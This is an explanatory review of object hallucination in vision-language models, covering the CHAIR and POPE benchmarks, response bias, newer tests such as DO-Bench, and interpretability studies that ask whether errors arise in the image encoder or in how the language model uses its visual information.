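# Visual grounding and language priors in object hallucination by vision-language models

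## What is object hallucination, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Object hallucination is the error of naming an object, or confirming that it is present, when the image does not contain it. The invented object usually fits the scene, such as a sink in a caption of a kitchen or a surfboard in a caption of a beach, so a reader who cannot see the image has little reason to doubt it.

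A vision-language model generates each word of a caption from the image and from its knowledge of which words tend to follow which. Much of the research on object hallucination tries to find out what inside the network determines the output when the two disagree. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for a related problem in people, that of judging whether some mental content came from perception or from their own imagination. Whether vision-language models do anything similar depends on how they combine image and text.

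### From photograph to word

For example, a user might ask a model to describe a photograph of a dining table. The table holds a bowl of broccoli, a cup and a bottle of water, and a vase stands on a windowsill behind it. There is no fork in the picture.

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder, a large language model, and a network that aligns the two (Li, Du and colleagues, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023). The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that records what the patch shows. The aligning network, often called the projector, converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, makes 576 image tokens from one image. These tokens enter the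 language model's input next to the user's request, and the same network then processes both.

That machinery is a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position in the input gather information from the positions before it, with weights that the network computes afresh each time. The position where the next word will go can therefore draw on the patch with the cup, on the user's request, and on the words of the caption so far. After the last layer the model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be fragments of words.) Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, write the step from scores to probabilities as

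$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \propto \exp \operatorname{logit}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the user's text, $y_{<t}$ the words already written and $y_t$ the next one. The model picks a word, adds it to the input and starts again. A wrong word thus becomes part of the evidence for the word after it.

Suppose a caption so far reads "Next to the bowl is a", and the text alone gives logits of 3 for "fork", 2 for "cup" and 1 for "spoon". These numbers are invented, and the example ignores all other words. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 67% for "fork", 24% for "cup" and 9% for "spoon". If the image tokens add 2 to the logit for "cup" and subtract 1 from the logit for "fork", "cup" rises to 84% and "fork" falls to 11%. If the image tokens had only a quarter of that influence, "fork" would still lead, by 51% to 40%. A real network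 mixes text and image information over dozens of layers instead of computing a simple sum, but the two sources compete in a similar way.

The first set of percentages is the language prior: the probabilities the model would give to the next word from the text alone. Visual grounding means that what the model says depends on what the image shows. Here, it is whatever moves the percentages away from the prior. A caption can be correct without being grounded. If there had been a fork on the table, the language prior alone would have produced the right word. In the extreme case, a model confidently describes a photograph it was never given.

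The prior is strong because developers train the language model on text before they connect it to images. They train the vision encoder separately on images, then align the two on pairs of images and captions, and finally tune the combination on instructions about images. So the language model has learned strong associations, such as between tables and forks, before it receives its first image token. Leng and colleagues showed the effect of such associations with a photograph of a black banana. As they added noise to the picture, the model assigned less probability to "black" and more to the more usual "yellow" and "green". Their remedy for hallucination is to subtract the scores that a distorted image produces.

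They also distinguish the language prior from another cause that is easily confused with it, statistical bias in the training images, where some objects often appear together. Forks lie next to bowls in photographs as well as in sentences, so the image tokens of a laid table may raise the probability of "fork" without any contribution from the text. Either cause can produce the same false caption, so counting errors cannot show which one was responsible.

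### Which errors belong to it

A description of the table can also get an attribute wrong, such as calling a white bowl blue, or a relation, such as putting the bottle in front of the bowl when it stands behind. It may also leave out the vase. Li and colleagues limit object hallucination to the presence of whole objects and exclude number, attributes and position. *H-POPE* (2024) first asks whether an object exists and then, for objects that do, whether it has a certain attribute. Some of its false attributes come from another object in the same image, so a model that detects blue somewhere in the image must still match it to the right object.

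A model can avoid hallucination by saying little, so missed objects need a separate measure. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses object coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) consider omitting an object less serious than hallucinating one. They argue that a caption is a summary, and cite research with visually impaired people, many of whom value correct captions over complete ones.

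### CHAIR: counting objects in captions

The 2018 paper also introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in a per-object and a per-sentence form:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues limited the count to the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A list of synonyms maps words to these kinds ("player" counts as a person), and a separate rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the image labels or the human-written captions. Using only one of these sources inflated the hallucination rates, because people leave objects out of captions and use "table" for many things not labelled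 "dining table".

Here is a caption for the photograph that has no fork: "A bowl of broccoli stands on a dining table. Next to it are a fork and a cup. There is a bottle at the back." The caption mentions six objects (bowl, broccoli, dining table, fork, cup, bottle), and the fork is not in the photograph, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/6, or about 17%. One of the three sentences mentions an absent object, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1/3, or about 33%. The caption includes five of the six objects in the photograph, omitting the vase, so coverage is 5/6.

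The captions of 2018 were single sentences, so counting sentences was the same as counting captions. Later work mostly counts whole captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and defines the second measure as the share of captions with at least one false object, so the caption above scores 100%. A longer caption is more likely to include a false object, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> figures from different papers may not measure the same quantity.

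Rohrbach and colleagues tested small recurrent networks built before large language models. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test images included a false object, and for nearly all the systems the most frequent false object was the dining table. The way the paper looked for causes is of more lasting interest than these figures. One captioner produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. A separate classifier that received only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A separate language model that received only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, then "spoon" and "bowl", so the captioner's error matched the prediction from the text rather than the one from the image.

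To generalise from this case, the researchers scored how well each system's object words agreed with the image-only classifier and with the text-only model. The more a system hallucinated, the more its errors tended to resemble the text-only model's rather than the classifier's. This correlation rests on a handful of stripped-down versions of a single captioner, but changes during training also support it. One captioner's errors resembled the language model's early in training and the image model's by the end, as if it learned to write fluent text before it learned to use the picture. A false object word can also affect the rest of the caption. When the researchers blocked one, the words after it changed 47.3% of the time.

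### POPE: asking yes or no

Five years later, when captioners built on large language models had arrived, CHAIR proved sensitive to factors other than hallucination, such as the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, to "generate a short caption of the image" and found a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 10.5%. When they asked it to "provide a brief description of the given image", the score rose to 18.8%, and the captions were about 40% longer. InstructBLIP, another open model of that year, had the best score with both prompts, but its captions were only about eight words long.

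Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), drops the caption and asks "Is there a fork in the image?" The answer is yes or no, which removes the parsing of free text. The original test took 500 MSCOCO images with more than three labelled objects each and put six questions to each image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

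- Random: any object missing from the image. For the dining table this might be a giraffe.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks, such as a person or a car.
- Adversarial: the missing objects that most often accompany those in the image. Here the fork comes in.

The researchers chose the adversarial objects based on what they had found in captions. In four 2023 models (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4), 56% to 66% of the objects hallucinated in images with a dining table were among the ten that most often appear with one. InstructBLIP's results on POPE fit this pattern, with accuracy falling from 88.7% for random absent objects to 81.4% for popular ones and 74.4% for adversarial ones. In all three settings, it correctly answered "yes" for 93 to 94% of the objects that were present. The published figures imply that it wrongly answered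 "yes" for about 16% of the random absent objects and about 45% of the adversarial ones, so these errors account for the whole decline.

Other models barely distinguished present objects from absent ones. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and MultiModal-GPT to every one. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right, is also 50%, and its recall, the share of present objects it affirms, is 100%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall and POPE's main measure, is therefore a respectable-looking 66.7%. This weakens one argument for POPE, that its score varies much less than CHAIR when the prompt is reworded. Li and colleagues showed this using LLaVA, whose F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, but a model that answers "yes" to every question will have a stable score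 under any wording.

This tendency towards one answer is a response bias, and it can change a model's score without changing what the model perceives. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. It can recognise 40 of the present objects from the image and rule out 20 of the absent ones. It answers the remaining 40 questions according to its bias.

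| Habit when the image does not decide | Present, answers "yes" | Present, answers "no" | Absent, answers "yes" | Absent, answers "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 70% |
| Half and half | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80% |
| Always "no" | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 90% |

Accuracy rises by twenty points and hallucination disappears between the first row and the last, but the model still recognises the same 40 objects and rules out the same 20. Accuracy rises because most of the undecided questions concern absent objects, as expected when a test selects plausible ones. If the undecided questions were split evenly between present and absent objects, answering "no" instead of "yes" to all of them would replace false "yes" answers with an equal number of false "no" answers, leaving accuracy unchanged. A method that only makes a model less likely to answer "yes" may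 therefore appear to improve its use of the image. Li and colleagues reported the share of "yes" answers beside each score, and a POPE result without that share, or without both error rates, is hard to interpret.

POPE has grown since. The version that Leng and colleagues used draws on three image collections and contains 27,000 questions.

### Newer benchmarks and current rates

When a method scores free captions by matching their words against image labels, it may count a true statement such as "No fork is visible" as a hallucination because it contains the word "fork". In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five open models. They separated mentions that assert an object's presence from those that merely name it, as in negations, hedges ("possibly a remote control"), pictures of things, and purposes ("a bench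 for people to sit on"). CHAIR counted about half of the unasserted mentions as hallucinations. A model could therefore improve its CHAIR score by hedging less, without describing the image more accurately.

Hsu and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 random MSCOCO images and counted only the objects it asserted were present. They found that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B named were absent ("7B" means seven billion parameters). For newer open models, the rates were 8.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7.0% for InternVL3-8B, 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Even these rates may be somewhat high, because the study used only the image labels to decide which objects were present, a method that Rohrbach and colleagues had found inflates the count. But LLaVA-1.5 names absent objects three to five times as often as the newer models, a gap too large for this inflation to explain,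 so a finding that rests on LLaVA-1.5 alone may not carry over to them.

Neither CHAIR nor POPE shows why a model failed. *DO-Bench*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tries to separate weak perception from the influence of text. It uses 124 AI-generated scenes, each with one object that is out of place and one expected object that the researchers erased. Four questions are about the out-of-place object in the full image. The first is neutral, and the other three follow a remark that the user suspects, believes or is certain that the object is absent. Four more follow the same pattern for the erased object, with the user now suggesting that it is present. The last two are neutral questions about the out-of-place object in closer crops of the image.

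Two scores summarise the answers. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average rate of false "no" answers on the two crops. PriorRobust is 100 minus the average area under the two curves that plot error against the firmness of the remarks, with each area expressed as a percentage of its maximum.

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
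| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8 | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (thinking) | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The closed models at the bottom lead mainly on PriorRobust, but two features of the design make it hard to conclude that they resist text better while perceiving about as well. First, the "prior" in PriorRobust is largely a user's claim, and a model may yield to a user's claim for reasons unrelated to how likely "fork" is after "Next to the bowl is a". The score therefore measures resistance to contradiction at least as much as freedom from the language prior. Second, PerceptionAbility comes only from questions whose right answer is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" would score 100. That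 may be why InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, scores higher than GPT-5.2.

Six of the ten questions per scene have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would be 60% accurate, well above the two oldest models in the table. For the three closed models, the published accuracy, recall and share of "yes" answers are inconsistent by four to six points. This is more than the differences in accuracy among the three, so their order means little. The gap between the old open models and the recent closed ones is much larger than four to six points. A smaller test, with the same ten questions for each of 50 real photographs, showed the same trends as the generated scenes.

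The design works as Wang and colleagues intended in one respect. They tested every combination of remark level and crop on four InternVL2.5 models with 2B to 38B parameters. Closer crops reduced false denials at every remark level, and firmer remarks increased them at every crop. The models' answers therefore depend on both what they can make out in the image and how much pressure the text applies.

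Hallucination rates also depend on how hard the task is. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests 29 models on questions about objects across several images at once, and their accuracy averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, while the best open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V-2.6, stayed just under 50%. All of these models now have successors.

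Developers' documents provide little information about object hallucination in the newest systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs", but this finding comes from a broad audit of behaviour and is not specific to images. The table of contents lists tests of factual hallucination and of multimodal skills such as computer use, but no object hallucination benchmark. The Anthropic model in DO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, is an older release, so its result of 85.2% is weak evidence about the current model.

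### Tools for looking inside a model

To find out which source produced a false "fork", researchers have to examine the network's activations, the vectors its layers compute to produce a word. They have a few standard tools for this.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. One might record the activations at the word "fork" in thousands of captions, label each case by whether the image contains a fork, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Success shows that the information exists in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something else, such as a typical turn of phrase. Hsu and colleagues included a useful control, a probe on a language model that receives only the text, so anything this probe gets right must come from the words.

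The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer, showing which word would score highest if the network stopped there. It can be used to find the layer where "cup" overtakes "fork", or to see which words an image token resembles. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this readout as a training signal. Adding the signal to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on POPE's popular questions, even when the training data came from a different task, on which ordinary fine-tuning alone had lowered POPE accuracy. However, the final scoring step may not suit an early layer's activations, so a layer may still contain information that the logit lens can't read.

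Activation patching tests whether activations at a particular place in the model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on a photograph with a fork and saves the activations, then runs it on the same scene without the fork and copies in the saved activations at one place, such as a single layer. If the logit of "fork" rises sharply, the answer depends on information carried there. Because everything else stays fixed, this is stronger evidence of causation than a probe provides, but the result holds only for that pair of inputs, so the test has to be repeated on many pairs.

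Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The direction is often the average difference between activations with and without some property. When it represents a concept such as "fork", steering is also called concept injection. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence what the model writes. However, adding the direction too strongly can make the model produce words through a mechanism it would never use on its own, so careful studies vary the strength and compare the effect with that of a random direction.

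## Does the model fail to see, or fail to use what it sees?

In the dining-table example, the caption "Next to the bowl is a" continued with "fork" when the image tokens had only a quarter of their normal influence. Their influence could be that small for two reasons. The vision encoder may have recorded the cup poorly, so the image tokens carried little information about it. Or the encoder may have recorded the cup well, but the language prior for "fork" outweighed that information in the layers that combine the two. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, call the first a visual-representation failure and the second a visual-utilization failure. The two failures need different remedies, because a better encoder will do little for a model whose later layers don't use what the encoder already supplies.

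The absent fork is a harder case than the cup. No patch of the photograph shows a fork, so a good encoding is one that differs reliably from the encoding of a table with a fork on it. Most of the experiments so far address the simpler question of whether the activations contain the colour, material or shape of an object in plain view.

### CLIP and the wrong answers of LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 takes its vision encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and short texts into vectors, placing matching images and texts close together. Researchers can therefore test the encoder without the language model. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the questions in POPE's random MSCOCO set that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. For each question, they computed the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector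 for "A photo of a [object]", and used it to predict whether the object was present. The predictions had 83.0% accuracy, 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall. Ren and colleagues concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors.

The figures support much less than that. The test counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a "no" about an object that is present. Let $\pi$ be the share of errors that concern present objects, and $A$, $P$ and $R$ CLIP's accuracy, precision and recall. CLIP's own mistakes are the present objects it misses, $\pi(1-R)$, and the absent objects it affirms, $\pi R(1-P)/P$. Together they make up $1-A$, so

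$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P} = \frac{0.170}{0.017 + 0.191} \approx 0.82$$

In about 82 of every 100 errors, then, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" about an object that was in the picture, and CLIP correctly classified 80 of these objects as present. In the other 18, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about an absent object. CLIP also classified about 16 of these as present, rejecting only 15%. Always answering "yes" would have been right in 82% of cases, about one point below CLIP. Only the 18 false "yes" answers are object hallucinations in the usual sense, and CLIP made the same mistake on most of them.

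The encoder may confuse those absent objects with something in the picture, or the cut-off for a "yes" may have been too low. Checking how often CLIP wrongly answers "yes" on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got right would help to decide between these explanations, because a low cut-off would produce many false "yes" answers there too.

The model's ordinary POPE results confirm the 82%. Ren and colleagues report a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which implies that 81% of its errors were missed objects. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 91.0% for the same model on POPE's random questions, which implies that only about 39% of its errors in that run were missed objects. The mix of errors therefore varies for the same model, and a diagnosis of "LLaVA-1.5's errors" may depend on the settings that produced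 them.

### How far the image moves the answer

The second experiment in *NoLan* compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B produces from image and text, $p_m$, with those its language model produces from the text alone, $p_u$. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y) \log \frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It averaged 1.20 on correct answers and 0.46 on wrong ones. Two other versions of the measure showed the same pattern. When the model was wrong, adding the image had changed its output less.

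We would expect this result if the language prior had overridden the image, but also if the image were poorly encoded, since image tokens that carry little information change the output little. Low confidence would have a similar effect. Suppose the text alone gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. An answer with 95% confidence then has a divergence of 0.49 from the text-only distribution, and one with 60% confidence has a divergence of only 0.02, whichever word it favours. If LLaVA-1.5 is less certain when it is wrong, which would not be surprising, that alone would bring its errors closer to such a text-only distribution.

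Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They define visual hallucination as output that is almost independent of the image given the text, and show that the output's dependence on the image, measured as conditional mutual information, equals the average divergence. The identity is correct, but the definition excludes encoder errors, the explanation that the experiment was supposed to test. If the encoder produced a false "fork" from a shadow on the tablecloth, that output would not be a hallucination under this definition, because it depends on the image.

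The language prior can determine an answer. When Ren and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, the model produced "seven" both with the picture and without it. This example doesn't show how often this happens or whether the encoder had recorded six dwarfs. Answering those questions requires examining the activations.

### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, examined the activations of ten open models. They used pictures with an altered property, similar to Leng and colleagues' black banana. Of these, 493 showed recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and 727 reversed the usual size difference between two objects. Each question therefore has a visual answer ("blue") and a prior answer ("yellow").

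The researchers applied the logit lens at the last input position, where the model produces its answer, and recorded the logits of the visual answer and the prior answer at every layer. They used the highest logit among six written forms of each word to avoid missing it because of its spelling. The crossover is the first layer where the visual answer's logit exceeds the prior answer's and remains higher in the next layer.

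| Model | Crossover, % of depth | Visual answer ahead at the end, % | Encoding ratio, successes to failures | Outputs flipped by patching, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro-7B | 36 | 91 | 1.01 | 82 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40 | 82 | 1.02 | 60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 | 91 | 1.20 | 78 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 96 | 1.00 | 68 |
| BLIP-2 | 62 | 92 | 1.09 | not tested |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 58 | 0.96 | 63 |
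| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 75 | 1.02 | 82 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 87 | 0.99 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 | 91 | 0.81 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 96 | 0.96 | 84 |

All the figures in the table are for colour. An early crossover does not make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross over at similar depths, but the visual answer finishes ahead in 96% of cases in one and 58% in the other. Larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL cross over earlier and follow the image more often, whereas LLaVA-1.5 follows it in 91% of cases at both sizes.

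Comparing successes with failures gives the most direct evidence about the encoder. For each object, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between the activations for the recoloured picture and those for the ordinary one, three quarters of the way to the crossover. If the model answers "yellow" because it never registered the blue, this distance should be smaller in the failures. In nine of the ten models, the distance was at most 9% larger in the successes, and in some it was larger in the failures. In the tenth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 20% larger in the successes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$).

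Distance reflects any difference between two pictures, so the researchers also trained linear probes on the seven smaller models. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In every model, the probes reached at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and at least 0.98 by the middle. Their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. Encoding strength predicted which individual answers would be right with an AUC of only 0.528.

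This is good evidence that the colour usually reaches the language model, with two reservations. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on attribute labels would be a more targeted test, because the activations might contain a correlated feature, such as a trace of the editing, instead of the colour. The division into successes and failures may also be imprecise. InternVL2-8B ranked the visual answer higher in only 58% of cases in the logit comparison, but its baseline accuracy was 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of the colour pictures. If many of its "failures" were correct answers, the two groups would look more alike than true successes and failures do.

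The paper's correlations between models add little. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two logits at the last layer, but at only 0.198 with encoding strength. Success means that the visual logit is higher at the last layer, so the gap almost restates the result it is supposed to predict. Raw distances, which ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 179 in DeepSeek-Janus-Pro, are hard to compare across networks whose activations have different scales.

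To test causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on 100 recoloured pictures each and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the ordinary picture. Replacing them at every position changed 60 to 84% of the outputs from the visual answer to the prior one. Replacing only the last position, a common method in studies of text-only models, changed 0 to 1%. Replacing only the text positions had almost no effect (0 to 2%), while replacing only the image tokens reproduced 70 to 101% of the full effect. So the answer depends on information spread across the image tokens, and later layers can apparently retrieve it again after a change at the last position.

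The patching does not show that the prior overrides the image. The donor activations come from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" is both the prior answer and the correct description of that picture. A model with no prior would also switch to "yellow" after the patch. The paper presents the lack of any change in the opposite direction as further support, but this follows from the same design. Using a donor banana in a third colour, such as red, would separate the effect of the prior from that of the donor picture.

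None of the ten models had to decide whether an object was there. Colour is also relatively easy for the encoder to capture, since one patch from the middle of the banana is enough, while a fork may occupy only a few patches at the edge of a plate. The size results are weaker still. When the researchers changed the question from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement fell to between 48 and 54%, close to chance, which suggests that the models were partly matching keywords.

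### What share of errors are failures of use?

Veikherman and colleagues tried to quantify the two kinds of failure. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in 6,074 crowded photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they looked for evidence of the correct answer in its image tokens, which come before the question in the input and so cannot contain anything taken from its wording. They applied the logit lens to the tokens inside the object's outline and counted how many rival words ("red", "blue") ranked below the correct one ("yellow"). A simple classifier combined these scores across all layers, and a second checked whether the question's words directed attention to the right region.

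Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. These are estimates of the share of utilization failures, but a classifier can miss evidence or find it where there is none. The paper therefore derives a lower bound. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the classifier finds no evidence, and $m_-$ the share after the researchers add noise to the object. If the classifier misses at least as often on truly absent evidence as on noised evidence, then

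$$\text{share of utilization failures} \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

For LLaVA-1.6, $m$ is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that $m_-$ was about 69%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%. Even by these conservative figures, most errors in both models occurred although the information was available. The assumption behind the bound is reasonable but hard to verify, since nobody can directly observe whether evidence is absent.

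When Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's region, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had detected evidence and 12% of the rest. This difference gives some independent support to the idea that the classifier identifies information the model fails to use. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so stronger attention to the right region is often not enough.

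Other tasks show the same gap between what the encoder represents and what the model answers. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-32B could tell which dot a line segment points to. A linear probe on the vision encoder recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees, but the errors in the model's answers were six to eight times larger than the probe's. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model whose training images contained at most 49 objects. A probe on its encoder could still recover much larger counts, such as 120, but the language model gave the wrong number. This failure looks more like a missing skill than a strong language prior, because the language model had never learned to connect those visual features with those number words.

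### Four steps to a missing word

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a gap in a caption. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text alone favours "volleyball". Before examining the model's completion, the researchers asked it questions in three stages:

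- Visual evidence: Is soccer being played in the image?
- Relationships: Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball?
- Misleading cues: Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer?

The fourth stage is the completion. Fang and colleagues studied cases where the model's text-only completion was wrong. They called a case biased if the model kept its wrong word after receiving the image, and unbiased if it corrected the word. Across Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 4B and 8B versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, accuracy in the biased cases averaged 9.8 points lower for visual evidence, 10.7 lower for relationships and 33.7 lower for misleading cues.

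The models often recognised that the women were playing soccer but did not deny that they were playing volleyball. In the biased cases, they answered only 16 to 30% of the misleading-cue questions correctly. Some of this may be response bias, because the right answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third. But a tendency to answer "yes" does not by itself explain why the models do so much worse on the biased cases than on the unbiased ones, which contain the same kinds of question. The third stage is also not a clean measure of perception, because the language prior may influence it too. The phrase "women playing volleyball on the beach" is as plausible in a question as in a caption.

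The cases in which a model passed all three stages are more informative. If strong priors regularly overruled correct perception, the completion should often be wrong here. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the prior as

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w^{\text{gold}})}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the word the model chooses from the text alone, $w^{\text{gold}}$ is the correct word, and both probabilities come from the text-only run. For scores below 0.99, the five models tested (the four above and Gemma 3 12B) completed 92.6 to 98.3% of these captions correctly. For scores of 0.99 or more, they still completed 89.9 to 95.6% correctly. The prior made a difference in the expected direction in every model, but the difference was only 2 to 8 points, and some of the groups held only about 50 captions.

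To isolate the prior, the researchers reworded captions without changing the visual details they mention. In a caption about a woman holding a mushroom up to a girl, for example, they replaced "holding up to" with "holding in front of". Weakening the prior this way could change the completion without changing the answers to the other questions. The researchers selected these pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs aren't evidence of how common such cases are.

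These results appear to conflict with the ten-model study, where probes found the colour equally well in successes and failures. In the present results, a model that could answer simple questions about the picture nearly always completed the caption correctly too, and caption failures were associated with wrong answers to those questions. The two findings are compatible if the activations contain the information but the model cannot use it for any answer, whether a completion or a "yes" or "no". In that case the problem lies somewhere between the encoder and the final choice of word, and competition between two words at the output only partly describes it.

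### When the encoder is at fault

Xu and colleagues make the strongest case that errors about object presence are errors of perception. They argue that the language prior matters most in long outputs, after much text has accumulated, and that short answers to questions such as POPE's depend more on the image. One of Ren and colleagues' measurements fits this argument. In longer answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the divergence between the model's outputs with and without the image fell from 1.36 at the first word fragment to 0.42 at the thirteenth, although later fragments also include many words that need no image.

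Xu and colleagues changed what the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B supplied and measured average accuracy on POPE:

| Change | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9 |
| Image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4 |

The first three changes show that poor visual information causes errors, but not that it caused the errors on clear images. The stronger encoder is a better test of that, and it removed 2.2 of the original 15.8 points of error, or about a seventh. The original encoder accounts for at least that share, because the replacement has weaknesses of its own, but the result falls well short of showing that most of these errors began in the encoder.

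Their other evidence is suggestive. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B ten questions about objects in each image, then compared 500 images with no wrong answers to 500 with at least one. The average similarity between the image's vector and its caption's vector was 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. Crowded pictures could explain both the errors and the poor match with a short caption. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer were too diffuse when the model missed an object, and too concentrated when it said an absent one was present. In the second case, the model had apparently mistaken something in the picture for the object, and an error caused purely by a language prior would not require that.

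Xu and colleagues also reversed the model's answers by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 16 of 255 levels. This shows that the visual features are fragile, but the researchers optimised those changes to cause errors, and ordinary photographs do not contain them. Fine-tuning on the altered images raised POPE accuracy to 88.1%, while the same procedure using captions with invented objects raised it only to 84.9%. The training adjusted the encoder, projector and language model together, so the gain does not show which of them had caused the errors.

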